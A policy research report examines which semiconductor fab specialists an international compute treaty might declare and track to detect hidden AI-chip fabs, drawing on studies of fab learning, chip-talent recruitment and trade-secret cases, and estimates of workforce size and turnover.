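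These companies already had working fabs, so an outsider's habits could conflict with existing ones. A hidden fab starting from nothing would have few habits to disrupt, and without veterans it would have to rely on beginners. The finding still suggests that a state would do better to move part of an existing team than to recruit experts from ten different companies. That gives the verifier another reason to take clustered departures seriously.

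Studies of costs and prices also disagree about how much fabs learn from experience. Irwin and Klenow (1994) looked at seven generations of memory chips and found only weak signs that experience with one generation helped with the next. The effect was marginally significant in two of the seven. NBER's *A Global Perspective on Industrial Policy and the Semiconductor Industry* (2024), a summary of work by Pinelopi Goldberg and four colleagues, reports learning rates for microprocessors and other non-memory chips from 2004 to 2015. The learning rate, roughly the fall in cost as experience accumulates, is 3.4 percent for a single company and process generation, and 4.7 percent when experience from the company's other generations is included. Both figures are far below what people in the industry usually assume.

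The same researchers found substantial learning across borders, and they think customers may spread it by passing advances from one producer to another. An article in the Taipei Times (2024) adds foreign investment and cross-border recruitment as likely channels, but the mechanism is unclear. A hidden fab would have no ordinary customers and could not openly invite foreign partners, so it would depend more on recruitment than the companies in these studies did. The recruits it would need cannot be identified from price data.

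### Repairing the machines and running the fab

Research on how fabs learn contains little about field-service engineers, but Appleyard and colleagues show why knowledge of the machines matters. They describe developing a new group of steps on new equipment as the hardest task in process development, because engineers have to learn the machine's peculiarities along with the process. Supreme had to develop some of its etching equipment jointly with the supplier because no available machine could do what the process required.

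A field-service engineer sees the same model of machine fail in many fabs and can recognize a fault that any one customer sees only once in several years. Equipment makers also tend to keep some of their diagnostic software and repair procedures to themselves. A hidden fab would have great difficulty with the most complex machines without the maker's help. It would have less trouble with older models, for which used parts and independent repairers are easier to find.

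However, the fab's own equipment engineers do much of the routine maintenance, and every subteam at Multiplex included one. If a treaty listed only the equipment makers' employees, a state could train the fab's equipment engineers to take over more repairs and then move them to the hidden site. A list that covers field service should therefore include both groups. Some people in either group could learn simple maintenance in months, but a rare fault in a complex machine may require years of experience. Without a published figure for training time, a treaty should not assume every repairer is equally hard to replace.

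Both case studies suggest that good fab management is essential. Less than six months before transferring its new process, Supreme switched the destination to a fab that used a different wafer size. It also began selling chips from the development fab before the process was ready, which took engineers away from finishing it. Appleyard and colleagues conclude that management and organization matter at least as much as basic technical knowledge or the workforce's skills.

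A hidden fab would need someone capable of making these decisions, but that person's absence may be a poor warning sign. A manager could oversee a hidden site while keeping a job at a declared one. A deputy could also take over, and deputies may already have learned most of what the job requires. Declaring fab managers would take little effort because there are few of them. Interviewing them may be more useful to inspectors than watching for their absence, because they know why experienced staff have left and who approved the departures.

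### Roles that a list might leave out

If a treaty's declarations cover lithography engineers, leaving out etch and deposition engineers would be hard to justify on technical grounds. Lithography had only one of the five subteams in Multiplex's transfer team. Etching caused some of Supreme's worst problems, and a state without EUV machines would have to use more etching and deposition to make fine patterns. Like lithography engineers, etch and deposition engineers know how their own machines behave, and their colleagues cannot easily take over.

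Mask makers are just as necessary. A fab cannot print a chip without a set of masks, and a small error in a mask may appear in every chip. But a few specialized shops usually make the masks, so inspectors could monitor those shops and check which fab ordered each mask. A state might still build a secret mask shop, and its engineers would then be worth declaring for the same reason as lithography engineers.

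Metrology staff provide the measurements that yield analysts need. Without them, a hidden fab could barely tell whether its process was working. But their skills overlap with those of defect analysts and equipment engineers, so a treaty could cover the more experienced metrology staff under those categories instead of creating another.

A new fab also needs builders who know how to keep particles, vibration and impurities out of a cleanroom. They finish their work before the fab makes its first useful chip. Many can build cleanrooms for drug factories and other industries, and one who changes employers may simply have taken another contract. Interviewing builders who have worked on a suspicious site would be more useful than keeping cleanroom builders on a permanent list.

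Packaging is easier to overlook because it often happens outside the fab. Supreme sent its chips abroad for packaging, and the packaging plant gave the small test batches low priority. This delayed development of the whole process, because some reliability tests need packaged chips. Packaging matters more for AI chips because they use stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and it matters even more if a state divides large chips into smaller ones. There is therefore a strong case for including packaging engineers in the declarations.

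High-bandwidth-memory engineers thin memory chips, align them and connect them vertically into stacks. One bad layer can ruin a whole stack. A hidden fab that made only processors could use memory from elsewhere, so the verifier might learn more by tracking the memory than by tracking the engineers. But a state with no outside supply would need these specialists to make its own.

Operators and chip designers are weaker candidates for declaration. Operators move wafers, watch machines and follow instructions, and automation already does much of this work. They need proper training, which Multiplex planned for during every transfer, but it is much easier to repeat than an integration engineer's experience. A list of operators would also be long and change often.

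Designers know things that fab engineers do not, but a state could copy an existing design. The design has to fit the process used to make it, so a hidden fab might still need a few designers to adapt it. But designers can work almost anywhere with the right software, and many work for companies that have never owned a fab, so if one of them changed jobs, the verifier would have little reason to suspect a hidden fab.

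### What AI can already do in a fab

The case for declaring yield analysts depends partly on how much of their work software can do. Kaushik's system, SemiFA, identifies the type of defect in an image of a wafer, proposes causes, estimates the severity and recommends a change to the recipe. It looks up recent machine alarms and the five most similar past cases. For example, it can connect an alarm about electrical drift in an etching machine to a ring of defects on the wafer. It produces a complete report in 48 seconds.

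SemiFA identified the type of defect correctly in 92.1 percent of 140 test images, but that figure does not cover how often it found the right cause. Another AI model graded the quality of its reasoning, and the grades were 0.86 points higher on a five-point scale when SemiFA had machine data and past cases as well as the image. About a third of the 930 images in the full dataset were synthetic, and a language model wrote the accompanying reports. SemiFA's own language model was small and far weaker than today's best, so newer systems could probably do better.

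*Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (2025) describes an agent that decides which databases and image-recognition tools to use, gathers the results and answers an engineer's questions. The agent could save an expert a lot of time and let a less experienced analyst find an old case that only a senior colleague would have remembered.

ISES's *Optimizing Yield at Scale Using Digital Twins* (2025), the abstract of a conference talk, describes how Intel simulates its machines, processes and logistics to catch yield problems early, because manual tuning is difficult for a process as complex as 18A. Intel also used a group of AI agents for eight months to manage key equipment in its fabs. 이 (2026) reports in *인텔 팹에 들어간 '에이전틱 AI'…이상 감지 30% 단축·750만 달러 절감*, an article in South Korea's Electronic Times, that the agents detected anomalies 30 percent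 faster than before and saved about $7.5 million a year in one case. Faster detection may reduce the number of people needed to watch the data, but not necessarily the number of engineers needed to make repairs.

Christa (2026) reports in *Wie Intel seine Chipfabriken auf KI-Agenten vorbereitet* that Intel wants AI agents to prepare decisions, improve the flow of production and send instructions to robots, though obstacles to an autonomous fab remain. The equipment maker Tokyo Electron is also using Nvidia's software for AI agents and robots in its digital products, according to Evertiq's *Tokyo Electron, Nvidia expand collaboration for agentic AI, robotics* (2026). Such products may eventually reduce the need for field-service visits, but diagnosing a fault is a different task from replacing a worn part in a cramped machine.

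Automation has so far weakened the case for declaring junior yield analysts and people who mainly monitor machine data. Senior analysts remain more useful to a hidden fab, especially when a new defect is unlike any on record. Integration engineers' knowledge could become less exclusive to them if companies start recording every failed experiment in a form that AI can search. A state could then copy part of that knowledge along with the recipe, without any engineer leaving a declared fab.

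## Cases in which chip specialists were recruited or withdrawn

Chipmakers have long hired one another's specialists, and a few of these moves have led to trials or press investigations that identify the people by role. In two other cases, equipment makers withdrew their staff from Chinese fabs. Most of these cases concern memory chips, and none involves a hidden fab for AI chips. Most of the employers operated openly. The cases still show which specialists a chipmaker wants when it is in a hurry.

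| Case | Specialists involved | Outcome | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung to CXMT, from 2015 | Development heads, a process-architecture engineer, an equipment-investment planner, a supplier's employee | 18-nanometer memory in mass production by 2023 | Convictions, with some trials and appeals still open in September 2026 |
| Samsung and SK Hynix to Choi Jinseog's companies, from 2018 | A former technology chief, a memory researcher, about 200 others | No fab in Xi'an, test wafers in Chengdu | Indictments |
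| Liang Mong-song to SMIC, 2017 | A head of process research | 14-nanometer production in 2019 | Company statements, his own letter |
| ASML to a Shenzhen laboratory, from about 2019 | Light-source and other lithography specialists | A prototype machine, no working chips by December 2025 | Anonymous sources in the press |
| Withdrawal from Fujian Jinhua, 2018 | Equipment makers' field staff, a partner's process engineers | Production stopped | Press reports |
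| Withdrawal from advanced Chinese fabs, 2022 | Equipment makers' field staff, other American employees | Existing fabs kept running | Press reports |

### Samsung's memory process and CXMT

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's leading maker of DRAM, the working memory in computers and the basis of the high-bandwidth memory in AI systems. According to SemiAnalysis, its founder had no DRAM process or patents when the company began in 2016. CXMT has publicly traced its technology to Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker. South Korean prosecutors trace CXMT's 18-nanometer process to Samsung, which spent 1.6 trillion won (about $1.1 billion) developing it.

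The prosecutors' case centers on Samsung's Process Recipe Plan, a document that lists the steps in order with the machine and settings for each. *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China* (Diep Anh, 2025) reports that an engineer copied about 600 steps into a notebook by hand because he expected Samsung to notice copied files or photographs. *"100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* (채, 2026), which is based on reporting by the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo, identifies him as Park, a process-architecture engineer. That job is close to process integration because it deals with the whole sequence. Park's notes filled 12 pages. CXMT's own first recipe had been poor, but after Park arrived the company quickly completed a plan of 615 steps and hardly changed their order afterwards.

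Leaked court documents describe a timetable that prosecutors call "Project Hefei", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM* (2026). Under it, CXMT was to get Samsung's DRAM recipe by September 2016, hire key Samsung engineers by October, finish development in July 2017 and start making 10,000 wafers a month in August 2018. In August 2016, before notes of the recipe arrived, CXMT had tried to work from its engineers' collective memory.

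If that is accurate, experienced people could not reconstruct the process without a document, or at least not in a few weeks. Most of the people on trial over the recipe say they did not know anyone had stolen it, and that former Samsung engineers developed the process from their combined experience and memories. Prosecutors point to a 98.2 percent match between CXMT's materials and Samsung's. Neither account is reassuring for a verifier, since in the prosecutors' version one integration specialist with a notebook saved the company years of work, and in the defendants' version a group of veterans needed no documents.

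CXMT had to do more work before it could produce chips from the recipe. Prosecutors say it adjusted the stolen data to suit its own equipment and then validated it (Heekyong Yang, Reuters, 2025). A second development team, led by another former Samsung employee, did much of this testing, according to DIGITIMES (2025). Prosecutors date CXMT's production of this class of memory to 2023, five years later than planned. The delay is only a rough measure of how hard the work was, because CXMT was already selling other memory chips by 2019.

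The courts have so far ruled on people whose jobs were quite different from Park's. In April 2026 the Seoul High Court sentenced Kim, a former Samsung department head who led CXMT's first development team, to six years and four months in prison. Prosecutors found that he had leaked documents on deposition and data on seven critical processes (Asia Business Daily, *Semiconductor Technology Leak to China*, 2026). An earlier appeal court had reduced his sentence because he had not directly taken part in leaking some of the core technology (Asia Today, *Ex-Samsung manager gets 6 years, 4 months in chip leak case*, 2026). The courts also convicted Bang, an employee of a Samsung supplier, of helping Kim pass an equipment maker's design data to CXMT. Park is still in China, under an Interpol notice.

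The day before Kim's sentence, another court sentenced a man named Jeon to seven years in prison. Lee (2026), in *Former Researcher Sentenced to Seven Years in Prison*, reports that CXMT paid him 2.9 billion won (about $2 million) over six years. English-language reports call him a researcher, but according to 채 he spent 28 years at Samsung estimating the cost of production-line equipment. He did the same kind of work at CXMT.

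Jeon's testimony shows what someone in that job can notice. In 2018 CXMT ordered the machines for a production line all at once, for 1.5 trillion won. A later change of recipe could leave a company with the wrong machines, so a company normally orders this way only if it is sure of its process. Jeon told the appeal court in September 2026 that the order had convinced him the recipe was Samsung's. In August he had testified that CXMT's leaders planned from the beginning to obtain it, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT planned to use stolen Samsung IP to develop its DRAM* (2026). He had denied everything at his first trial and was hoping for a shorter sentence, so he had a reason to blame his employers, but his reasoning about the order makes sense on its own. Equipment planners know which machines a fab has bought and how many wafers it expects to make, so inspectors would have good reason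 to interview them even if a hidden fab could manage without them.

Suppliers were a second route to the same knowledge. Prosecutors say that CXMT obtained SK Hynix's DRAM technology through a subcontractor in 2020. In a separate case in January 2021, they charged 17 people linked to a Korean equipment maker and its partners with passing Samsung and SK Hynix technology to China. Asia Business Daily's *17 Associates of Partner Companies Indicted for Illegally Transferring Semiconductor Technology* (2021) lists among the accused the heads of the equipment maker's research institute and process group, its factory manager and a sales leader. Equipment makers need some knowledge of their customers' processes to sell them suitable machines, and these people could pass on what they knew without leaving their jobs.

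Estimates of how many Koreans CXMT employs vary widely. *CXMT's South Korean hiring spree* (Chen, 2026) quotes a conservative industry estimate of more than 200 engineers and says that Chinese companies have moved from broad recruitment to targeting core research staff. CXMT has 7,491 research and development staff (Edaily, 2026), so 200 would be less than 3 percent of them. But *South Korea Faces Talent Exodus* (TrendForce, 2025) repeats a newspaper's claim that 35 percent of CXMT's engineers are Korean, which would be about 2,600 people if that share refers to the same research and development staff. Neither source explains who did the counting. The company's prospectus is firmer evidence about its senior staff. *CXMT IPO filing reveals Micron and Samsung alumni* (Chen, 2026) finds former employees of both companies in central roles in its memory business.

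### The planned copy of a Samsung fab in Xi'an

Choi Jinseog worked on memory chips at Samsung for 17 years and later served as a chief technology officer at SK Hynix. In 2018 his Singapore consultancy won a contract from Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, to help set up a memory fab in China that was to process 100,000 wafers a month with 20-nanometer technology. Reuters (2023), which saw the sealed indictment, reports that Choi allegedly hired many employees from Samsung and its affiliates within months.

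Asia Business Daily's *Prosecutors Indict Former Executive for Replicating Samsung Electronics' Semiconductor Factory in China* (2023) reports that more than 200 people were recruited from Samsung and SK Hynix. The site for the replica was 1.5 kilometers from Samsung's fab in Xi'an. According to the indictment, an employee of an architecture firm supplied information on managing the cleanroom, and an employee of a construction supervision firm supplied blueprints. Choi, the former executive, denied the charges. His lawyer said that public standards cover cleanroom design and that experts could work out the layout from a satellite picture.

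Foxconn withdrew and Choi never built the fab, so the case shows whom he thought he needed but not whether they would have succeeded. It also suggests that facilities knowledge matters more than its low profile implies. However, the contractors' employees allegedly passed on documents without joining the project, so a list of cleanroom builders would have shown nothing unusual.

Choi got further with a second company. He founded Chengdu Gaozhen with local government money in 2020, and about 200 Korean engineers joined him there, according to Korean media cited by Asia Financial (2024). One of them was Oh, a senior memory researcher from Samsung who became head of development. Prosecutors charged Choi and Oh in September 2024. Asia Business Daily's *'4 Trillion Invested' Former Samsung Electronics Executives Smuggling Core Semiconductor Technology* (2024) reports that the company allegedly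 developed a 20-nanometer process in 18 months, which usually takes chipmakers four to five years.

The company made pilot wafers but failed at mass production. Prosecutors described that failure in June 2023, only weeks after Choi's arrest, so the arrest is very unlikely to have caused it. The company may have lacked money, machines or the skills to raise its yield, and the indictments do not show which. About 200 veterans, allegedly working from Samsung's process information, were apparently enough to make test wafers quickly. A verifier should still take a team of that size seriously, because a hidden AI fab would not need to match a commercial memory maker's output or prices.

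### Liang Mong-song's move to SMIC

Liang Mong-song's move from TSMC to Samsung is the best-known case involving a single specialist. Liang, a senior research director, left TSMC in 2009, taught at a South Korean university with close ties to Samsung, and joined Samsung in 2011. TSMC sued him, and in 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld a ruling that he had disclosed TSMC's secrets and could not work for Samsung until the end of that year.

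SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, appointed Liang Mong-song co-chief executive in October 2017. Taiwanese courts had found that he disclosed TSMC's trade secrets to Samsung, where he worked before SMIC. No court has made a similar finding about his move to SMIC, which broke no restriction then in force. SMIC had been struggling with its 28-nanometer process, yet it began volume production at 14 nanometers in late 2019. A Huawei phone on sale in 2023 contained a 7-nanometer SMIC chip.

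Liang claimed much of the credit in a resignation letter that leaked in December 2020, writing that he had led SMIC through five generations of technology in about three years. He also mentioned the more than 2,000 engineers who had done the work with him. He did not go through with the resignation. SMIC's budget and equipment, among other things, also changed in those years, so the dates alone cannot show how much depended on Liang. He could bring experience of choosing between technical approaches, which can keep a large team from working for a year on one that fails. A state that already has people like him would not have to recruit from abroad, so a verifier would see no border crossing to ask about.

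### Former ASML engineers in the Shenzhen project

The laboratory in Shenzhen was building a lithography machine, so it recruited people who knew how to design one, including recently retired ASML engineers born in China. Recruiters preferred retirees because they had the knowledge but faced fewer professional constraints than current employees. Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light-source technology, was recruited to China's wider EUV effort. According to the December 2025 Reuters report, his team at a Shanghai research institute filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months.

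About 100 recent graduates did much of the other work, taking apart and reassembling components from EUV and older lithography machines. A camera over each desk recorded their work, and those who reassembled a component successfully earned a bonus. People close to the project considered this work essential but said reverse engineering would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. The veterans' knowledge therefore let the project draw on recent graduates, a far larger group that no list based on past experience would cover.

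The prototype lags behind ASML's machines largely because the project has struggled to obtain optics like those ASML buys from the German company Zeiss. Even a senior ASML engineer may not know how to make these optics, so a treaty that tried to track the people behind EUV machines would also have to cover suppliers like Zeiss.

In 2026 Reuters reported that a Chinese producer had started making immersion lithography machines, an older type that prints through a thin film of water, and that the EUV prototype was still years from production. The immersion machines matter more to a hidden fab in the near term. A state that makes its own lithography machines also employs its own people to install and repair them, and a list of ASML's service staff would not include those workers.

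Reuters took the count of Lin's patents from patent filings, but most of what it reports about the Shenzhen recruits comes from anonymous sources. A second source confirmed the false identity cards. No court has tested the account, which is also less relevant to fab roles than it looks, because designing a light source and keeping a lithography machine aligned on a production line are different jobs.

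### When equipment makers withdrew their staff

Fujian Jinhua was a Chinese company building a DRAM fab with process technology from UMC, a Taiwanese contract chipmaker. *The Fab visualizations* describes it as a project with no real technology base and planned capital of about $5.65 billion. US prosecutors alleged that former Micron employees had brought the technology to UMC. One of them, Stephen Chen, had been president of Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary and later became president of Jinhua. UMC pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020, but a US judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024.

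On October 29, 2018, the US government announced that American companies would need a license to supply Jinhua. According to press reports from the following days, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA recalled engineers who had been installing and adjusting machines at the fab. UMC suspended its development work. By early 2019, the press was reporting that Jinhua would stop production.

Jinhua lost its installers, spare parts, future machine deliveries and process partner within about a week, so it is unclear which loss stopped it. The timing is weak evidence that losing the installers mattered more than losing the parts. A fab without new parts can usually run until something breaks or its stocks run out, but one with half-installed machines needs installers immediately. Jinhua was still preparing for volume production, the stage when it depended most on outside help. UMC's engineers,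 however, may have been just as hard to replace as the equipment makers' staff.

The withdrawals of October 2022 affected fabs that were already running. A new US rule barred Americans from supporting advanced chipmaking in China without a license and also restricted the sale of machines and parts. The Wall Street Journal reported that KLA and Lam Research had withdrawn staff from Yangtze Memory Technologies, China's leading maker of flash memory, stopped supporting machines there and paused the installation of new ones. The company, which had several years of production experience and its own equipment engineers, still kept producing and later released more advanced chips.

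ASML's response comes closest to separating the effect of withdrawing staff from that of withholding machines. The Dutch company told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers, but it could still ship older lithography machines from Europe, and it expected only a limited effect on its business the following year. Colleagues of other nationalities could presumably take over much of the service work. The rule also affected managers. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies, and some had to choose between their job and their citizenship.

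The two withdrawals suggest that a new fab needs field-service engineers more urgently than an established one, although the fabs also differed in experience and in their stocks of parts. A hidden fab would start in Jinhua's position, with hundreds of machines to install before it could make its first useful chip, and an equipment maker would have to send people for months. The installers may therefore be worth declaring even if the fab's own staff could later take over routine repairs.

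### Which roles recruiters wanted, and how many people

The recruiters in these cases mostly wanted people who could lead the development of an entire process. Kim, Oh, Choi and Liang had all held senior development or research posts, and Park knew how the steps fitted together. In the CXMT case, Kim also seems to have recruited others. Choi Eun-sol (2025), reporting on Kim's appeal, mentions signs that he lured many technical staff from Samsung and its affiliates with high salaries. A well-known leader can bring former colleagues who already trust each other, and the earlier evidence suggests that a fab learns faster with an existing team than with strangers.

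Companies recruited these leaders because they had no such people of their own, whereas a state that already runs leading-edge fabs has deputies it could send. The Korean cases are therefore better evidence for declaring process-integration engineers than fab managers. CXMT already had a former Samsung department head in charge of development, but according to 채, its recipe was poor until Park arrived.

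Several specialists who matter in a fab hardly appear in these accounts. No account identifies a yield analyst, although Park's notes allegedly contained information on improving yields. The only lithography specialists are machine designers, and field-service engineers appear only in the withdrawal cases. Some of the smaller cases involve work that a list of key personnel might overlook. In May 2026 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered a new trial for a former Samsung Engineering employee who took ultra-pure-water technology to a Chinese chip consultancy, according to Financial News' *Supreme Court Says Semiconductor 'Ultra-Pure Water Technology' Also Qualifies* (2026). Financial News also reports that a Samsung Display employee photographed confidential files before leaving to build automation systems for display and chip factories in China.

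Roles can be missing from court records for reasons unrelated to their importance. South Korean prosecutors charge people with taking protected information, so the accused tend to be those who left evidence such as a notebook, a photograph or a file on a server. *Former SK Hanik Employee Who Stole Trade Secrets* (Baek, 2026) describes another such case, in which an SK Hynix employee took technical data to get a job at a Huawei subsidiary. A repair specialist who moved with 20 years of experience and no documents would have left prosecutors little evidence. Undiscovered moves are also missing, and the people who made them were probably more careful. The cases also can't be used to estimate a success rate, because engineers who changed employers and made no difference at the new one rarely attract prosecutors or reporters.

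The number of people needed depends on whether one counts only the recruited experts or everyone who did the work. Park alone may have supplied the missing recipe, and Choi hired about 200 people and got as far as test wafers. But CXMT now has more than 7,000 research staff, Liang had more than 2,000 engineers, and the Chinese EUV effort involves thousands of people across many organizations. In every case, the experts depended on a much larger group of less experienced engineers who were ready to carry out the work.

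The departure of even one integration specialist can matter to a verifier if the recruiting state already has the rest of the workforce. A hidden fab would also need many people who are not on any short list of experts, so watching for groups of ordinary process and equipment engineers who leave together could reveal a project even if its leaders had never changed jobs.

### How recruits stayed out of sight

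Before joining CXMT, Kim allegedly pretended to work for a Chinese fertilizer plant, which helped him evade his non-compete agreement and South Korea's intelligence service. Other recruits joined under the name of a fertilizer company that CXMT had set up, or traveled to Hefei through another city. Diep Anh describes front companies that often changed offices, and four heart symbols used as an agreed signal that a colleague had been arrested or could not leave the country.

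Park copied the recipe in 2016. According to 채, investigators found photographs of it only in 2022, when they searched a server in a separate case about deposition equipment. A personnel declaration might have prompted questions much earlier. If Samsung had reported that a department head in memory development was leaving for a fertilizer company, an inspector could have found that odd without knowing anything about DRAM. But the recruits could have invented a better cover, such as a university post or early retirement, so the verifier would have to check a sample of destinations instead of relying on the declarations alone.

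Claiming that a specialist had retired would be a convenient cover, because such claims are often true. Park allegedly recruited retired Samsung experts who had gone into teaching, and people who had been unhappy at the company. Liang was teaching before he joined Samsung, and the Shenzhen project favored recent retirees. Choi had left Samsung 17 years before he won the Foxconn contract, though he had worked at SK Hynix in between. A rule that ended tracking when people retired, or five years after they left a particular fab, would have missed some of the most useful recruits in these cases.

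Companies cannot easily fill that gap alone. European privacy laws limit ASML's ability to track former employees, and the company has found confidentiality agreements hard to enforce across borders. Nationality is also an unreliable guide, since some recruits who had become citizens of other countries reportedly received Chinese passports and kept their other passports as well. A treaty would need to give each person a record that stays valid when they change employer, name or passport.

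Inspectors may find recruiters more easily than recruits. In December 2024 prosecutors charged another former Samsung executive, also called Choi, with arranging moves to Choi Jinseog's company. According to Asia Business Daily's *Former Samsung Executive Facing Trial in Custody* (2024), he took 20 percent of each recruit's annual salary and earned about 300 million won. At that rate the recruits' salaries totaled about 1.5 billion won, equivalent to five people earning 300 million won each. The company must have found most of its 200 Koreans in other ways, perhaps through former colleagues. Inspectors could therefore learn names that no employer's records contain by asking specialists who has tried to recruit them. Two ASML employees, for example, told Reuters that Huawei's recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020.

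## Workforce figures on list size and turnover

Choi Jinseog had about 200 Korean engineers when his Chengdu company reached the test-wafer stage. Whether a verifier would notice a team of this size leaving its usual work depends on how many people are on the list and how many of them change jobs in an ordinary year. Chip companies report their total staff and often their turnover, but they rarely say how many lithography engineers or yield analysts they employ. Official statistics are no more precise. The US occupational classification has a category for semiconductor processing technicians, but it groups semiconductor engineers with electrical, chemical, industrial and materials engineers from every other industry. Any count by role therefore has to start from company totals and rely on assumptions for the rest.

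### From company totals to fab engineers

Scher and colleagues count 896,000 employees at ten hardware companies, but many of them could not help run a fab. These include people who work on phones at Huawei and Samsung; the staff of Nvidia and AMD, which have no fabs; and the staff of ASML, which makes chipmaking machines.

Job categories help narrow the count further. TSMC's *2025 Sustainability Report* divides the company's 90,557 permanent employees into 9,582 managers, 44,690 professionals, 11,368 assistants and 24,917 technicians. Most fab engineers are presumably among the professionals, along with researchers, accountants and lawyers.

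| Step | People remaining |
|---|---|
| All ten companies | 896,000 |
| Leave out Nvidia, AMD, ASML and Huawei | 582,000 |
| Count only 30% of Samsung's 263,000 staff (assumed) and use TSMC's 2025 figure | 404,000 |
| Keep only professionals, at TSMC's share of 49.4% (assumed for the other companies) | 200,000 |
| Keep only engineers who work in fabs, half of the professionals (assumed) | 100,000 |

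The result could easily be wrong by half in either direction. Intel's figure dates from 2023, before large job cuts, which makes the total too high. Leaving out CXMT, smaller chipmakers and Huawei's own chipmaking staff makes it too low.

The guess by Scher and colleagues that a few thousand researchers are crucial is harder to check, because it depends on what counts as crucial. SMIC's figures give some idea of how much an experience requirement would shorten a list. The company had 19,952 employees at the end of 2025, according to Morningstar's *Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corp*. SMIC's annual report lists 2,403 research and development staff, 84 percent of them under 40. If a treaty used age as a crude stand-in for long experience and covered only research and development staff aged 40 or over, SMIC would declare 381 people. That figure leaves out engineers who run production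 lines.

### From one fab to one country

The other way to estimate the numbers is to start with a single fab. TSMC shipped the equivalent of 15 million 12-inch wafers in 2025, or 1.25 million a month. It had 72 employees for every 1,000 wafers a month. At that rate, a fab processing 30,000 wafers a month would account for about 2,200 employees, including its share of researchers and office staff. Leading-edge wafers go through more steps than older ones, so this estimate uses 3,000 employees. With TSMC's mix of jobs, about 320 of them would be managers and 1,480 professionals.

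The next table divides this imaginary fab's work among the five roles. The lithography entry is based on the assumptions that each wafer needs 80 exposures and that one machine can make 80,000 exposures a month, so the fab needs 30 machines.

| Role | Staffing assumption | One fab | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography engineers | Four for each of 30 machines | 120 | 1,500 |
| Process-integration engineers | 20 for each of five sections of the process | 100 | 1,250 |
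| Yield and defect analysts | As many as the integration engineers | 100 | 1,250 |
| Field-service engineers | One for every eight of 800 machines | 100 | 1,250 |
| Senior fab managers | One in ten of the fab's managers | 30 | 375 |
| Total | | 450 | About 5,600 |

The column for Taiwan assumes 12.5 fabs of this size. TSMC earns 74 percent of its revenue from wafers made with 7-nanometer and finer processes, but customers pay far more for these wafers than for others, so they must be a much smaller share of its output. If that share is 30 percent and TSMC makes nearly all of them in Taiwan, leading-edge production there is 375,000 wafers a month.

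The staffing assumptions are the weakest part of this estimate because none of them comes from a published staff list. If real fabs have between half and twice as many people in these roles as assumed, Taiwan's total would be between 2,800 and 11,200. The total also depends on how a treaty defines field service. If the definition included the fab's own equipment engineers, as the evidence on repairs suggests it should, it would add 200 people per fab and 2,500 in Taiwan, at one engineer for every four machines.

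An inspector with access to one leading-edge fab could replace most of these assumptions with data in a few days by comparing the fab's payroll with its list of machines. Drafters could ask for such a trial before settling the treaty's scope.

### Three possible lists

The same assumptions give rough sizes for a narrow, a middle and a broad list. The worldwide figures for the narrow and middle lists include an assumed ten more fabs of the same size to represent leading-edge fabs outside Taiwan.

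| List | Who is on it | Taiwan | Worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Senior fab managers and the one in ten integration engineers who lead a team | 500 | 900 |
| Middle | Everyone in the five roles at leading-edge sites | 5,600 | 10,000 |
| Broad | All fab engineers, including those in older fabs | 22,000 | 100,000 |

A verifier could get to know everyone on the narrow list, but many of these people are already easy to find. SMIC's annual report, for example, names Liang Mong-song as co-chief executive and identifies three other executives as "core technicians". A state could also avoid the list by sending deputies. A large chipmaker evidently has many who are nearly ready for a senior job, since TSMC filled 90.1 percent of its management vacancies by promotion from within in 2025.

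The middle list would include most of the deputies. A state would have to take some people from this list to staff a hidden fab with leading-edge specialists in the five roles. The list would still omit etch and deposition engineers, packaging engineers and capable people in older fabs.

The broad list would cover nearly all of these groups, but also tens of thousands of engineers whose departure would give the verifier almost no information.

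### How often people leave

Recent turnover at the two companies with comparable figures is low:

| Company | Staff | Year | Turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC (Taiwan) | All | 2021 | 6.8% |
| TSMC (Taiwan) | All | 2024 | 3.5% |
| TSMC (Taiwan) | All | 2025 | 2.9% |
| TSMC (Taiwan) | In their first year | 2021 | 17.6% |
| TSMC (Taiwan) | In their first year | 2025 | 5.7% |
| ASML (Netherlands) | All | 2024 | 3.8% |
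| ASML (Netherlands) | All | 2025 | 4.1% |

The 2021 figures for TSMC come from TweakTown's *TSMC struggles to keep new engineers, warns of power + water issues*, and those for ASML come from its *Reporting on sustainable long‑term value creation*. They cover whole companies, not individual countries or roles. Turnover may be higher in mainland China, where SMIC describes fierce competition for engineers among a growing number of chip companies and warns that losing many of them could hurt its business.

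Turnover also depends on how well the industry is doing. TSMC's turnover more than halved between 2021 and 2025, while its average spending on pay and benefits per employee rose by about 70 percent. A compute treaty that limited the production of AI chips could push turnover back up by causing layoffs. Turnover might then be highest in the treaty's first years, when the verifier would have the least experience telling ordinary departures from suspicious ones.

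Even a healthy company can lay off many specialists at once. Evertiq's *ASML plans 1,700 job cuts despite record 2025 result and strong outlook* (2026) describes a reorganization that assigns most engineers to specific products and eliminates some leadership roles. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* gives a workforce of more than 44,000, so turnover of 4.1 percent means about 1,800 departures a year. The 1,700 planned cuts could nearly double that number. A state that wanted a few lithography specialists for a secret project could more easily hire them in such a year, because they would be looking for work and their departure would need no explanation.

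### What it takes to keep the list current

Suppose that a list has 10,000 people and that a newcomer replaces everyone who leaves. The state would have to report this many changes each year:

| Turnover | Departures | Arrivals | Total changes | Names on the list if leavers stay for five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | 290 | 290 | 580 | 11,450 |
| 5% | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 12,500 |
| 15% | 1,500 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 17,500 |

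The last column adds five years of departures to the 10,000 people currently in declarable roles. It is an upper estimate, because some leavers take a similar job with another declared employer and so are already among the 10,000. If half of all leavers did so, the list at 5 percent turnover would have 11,250 names instead of 12,500.

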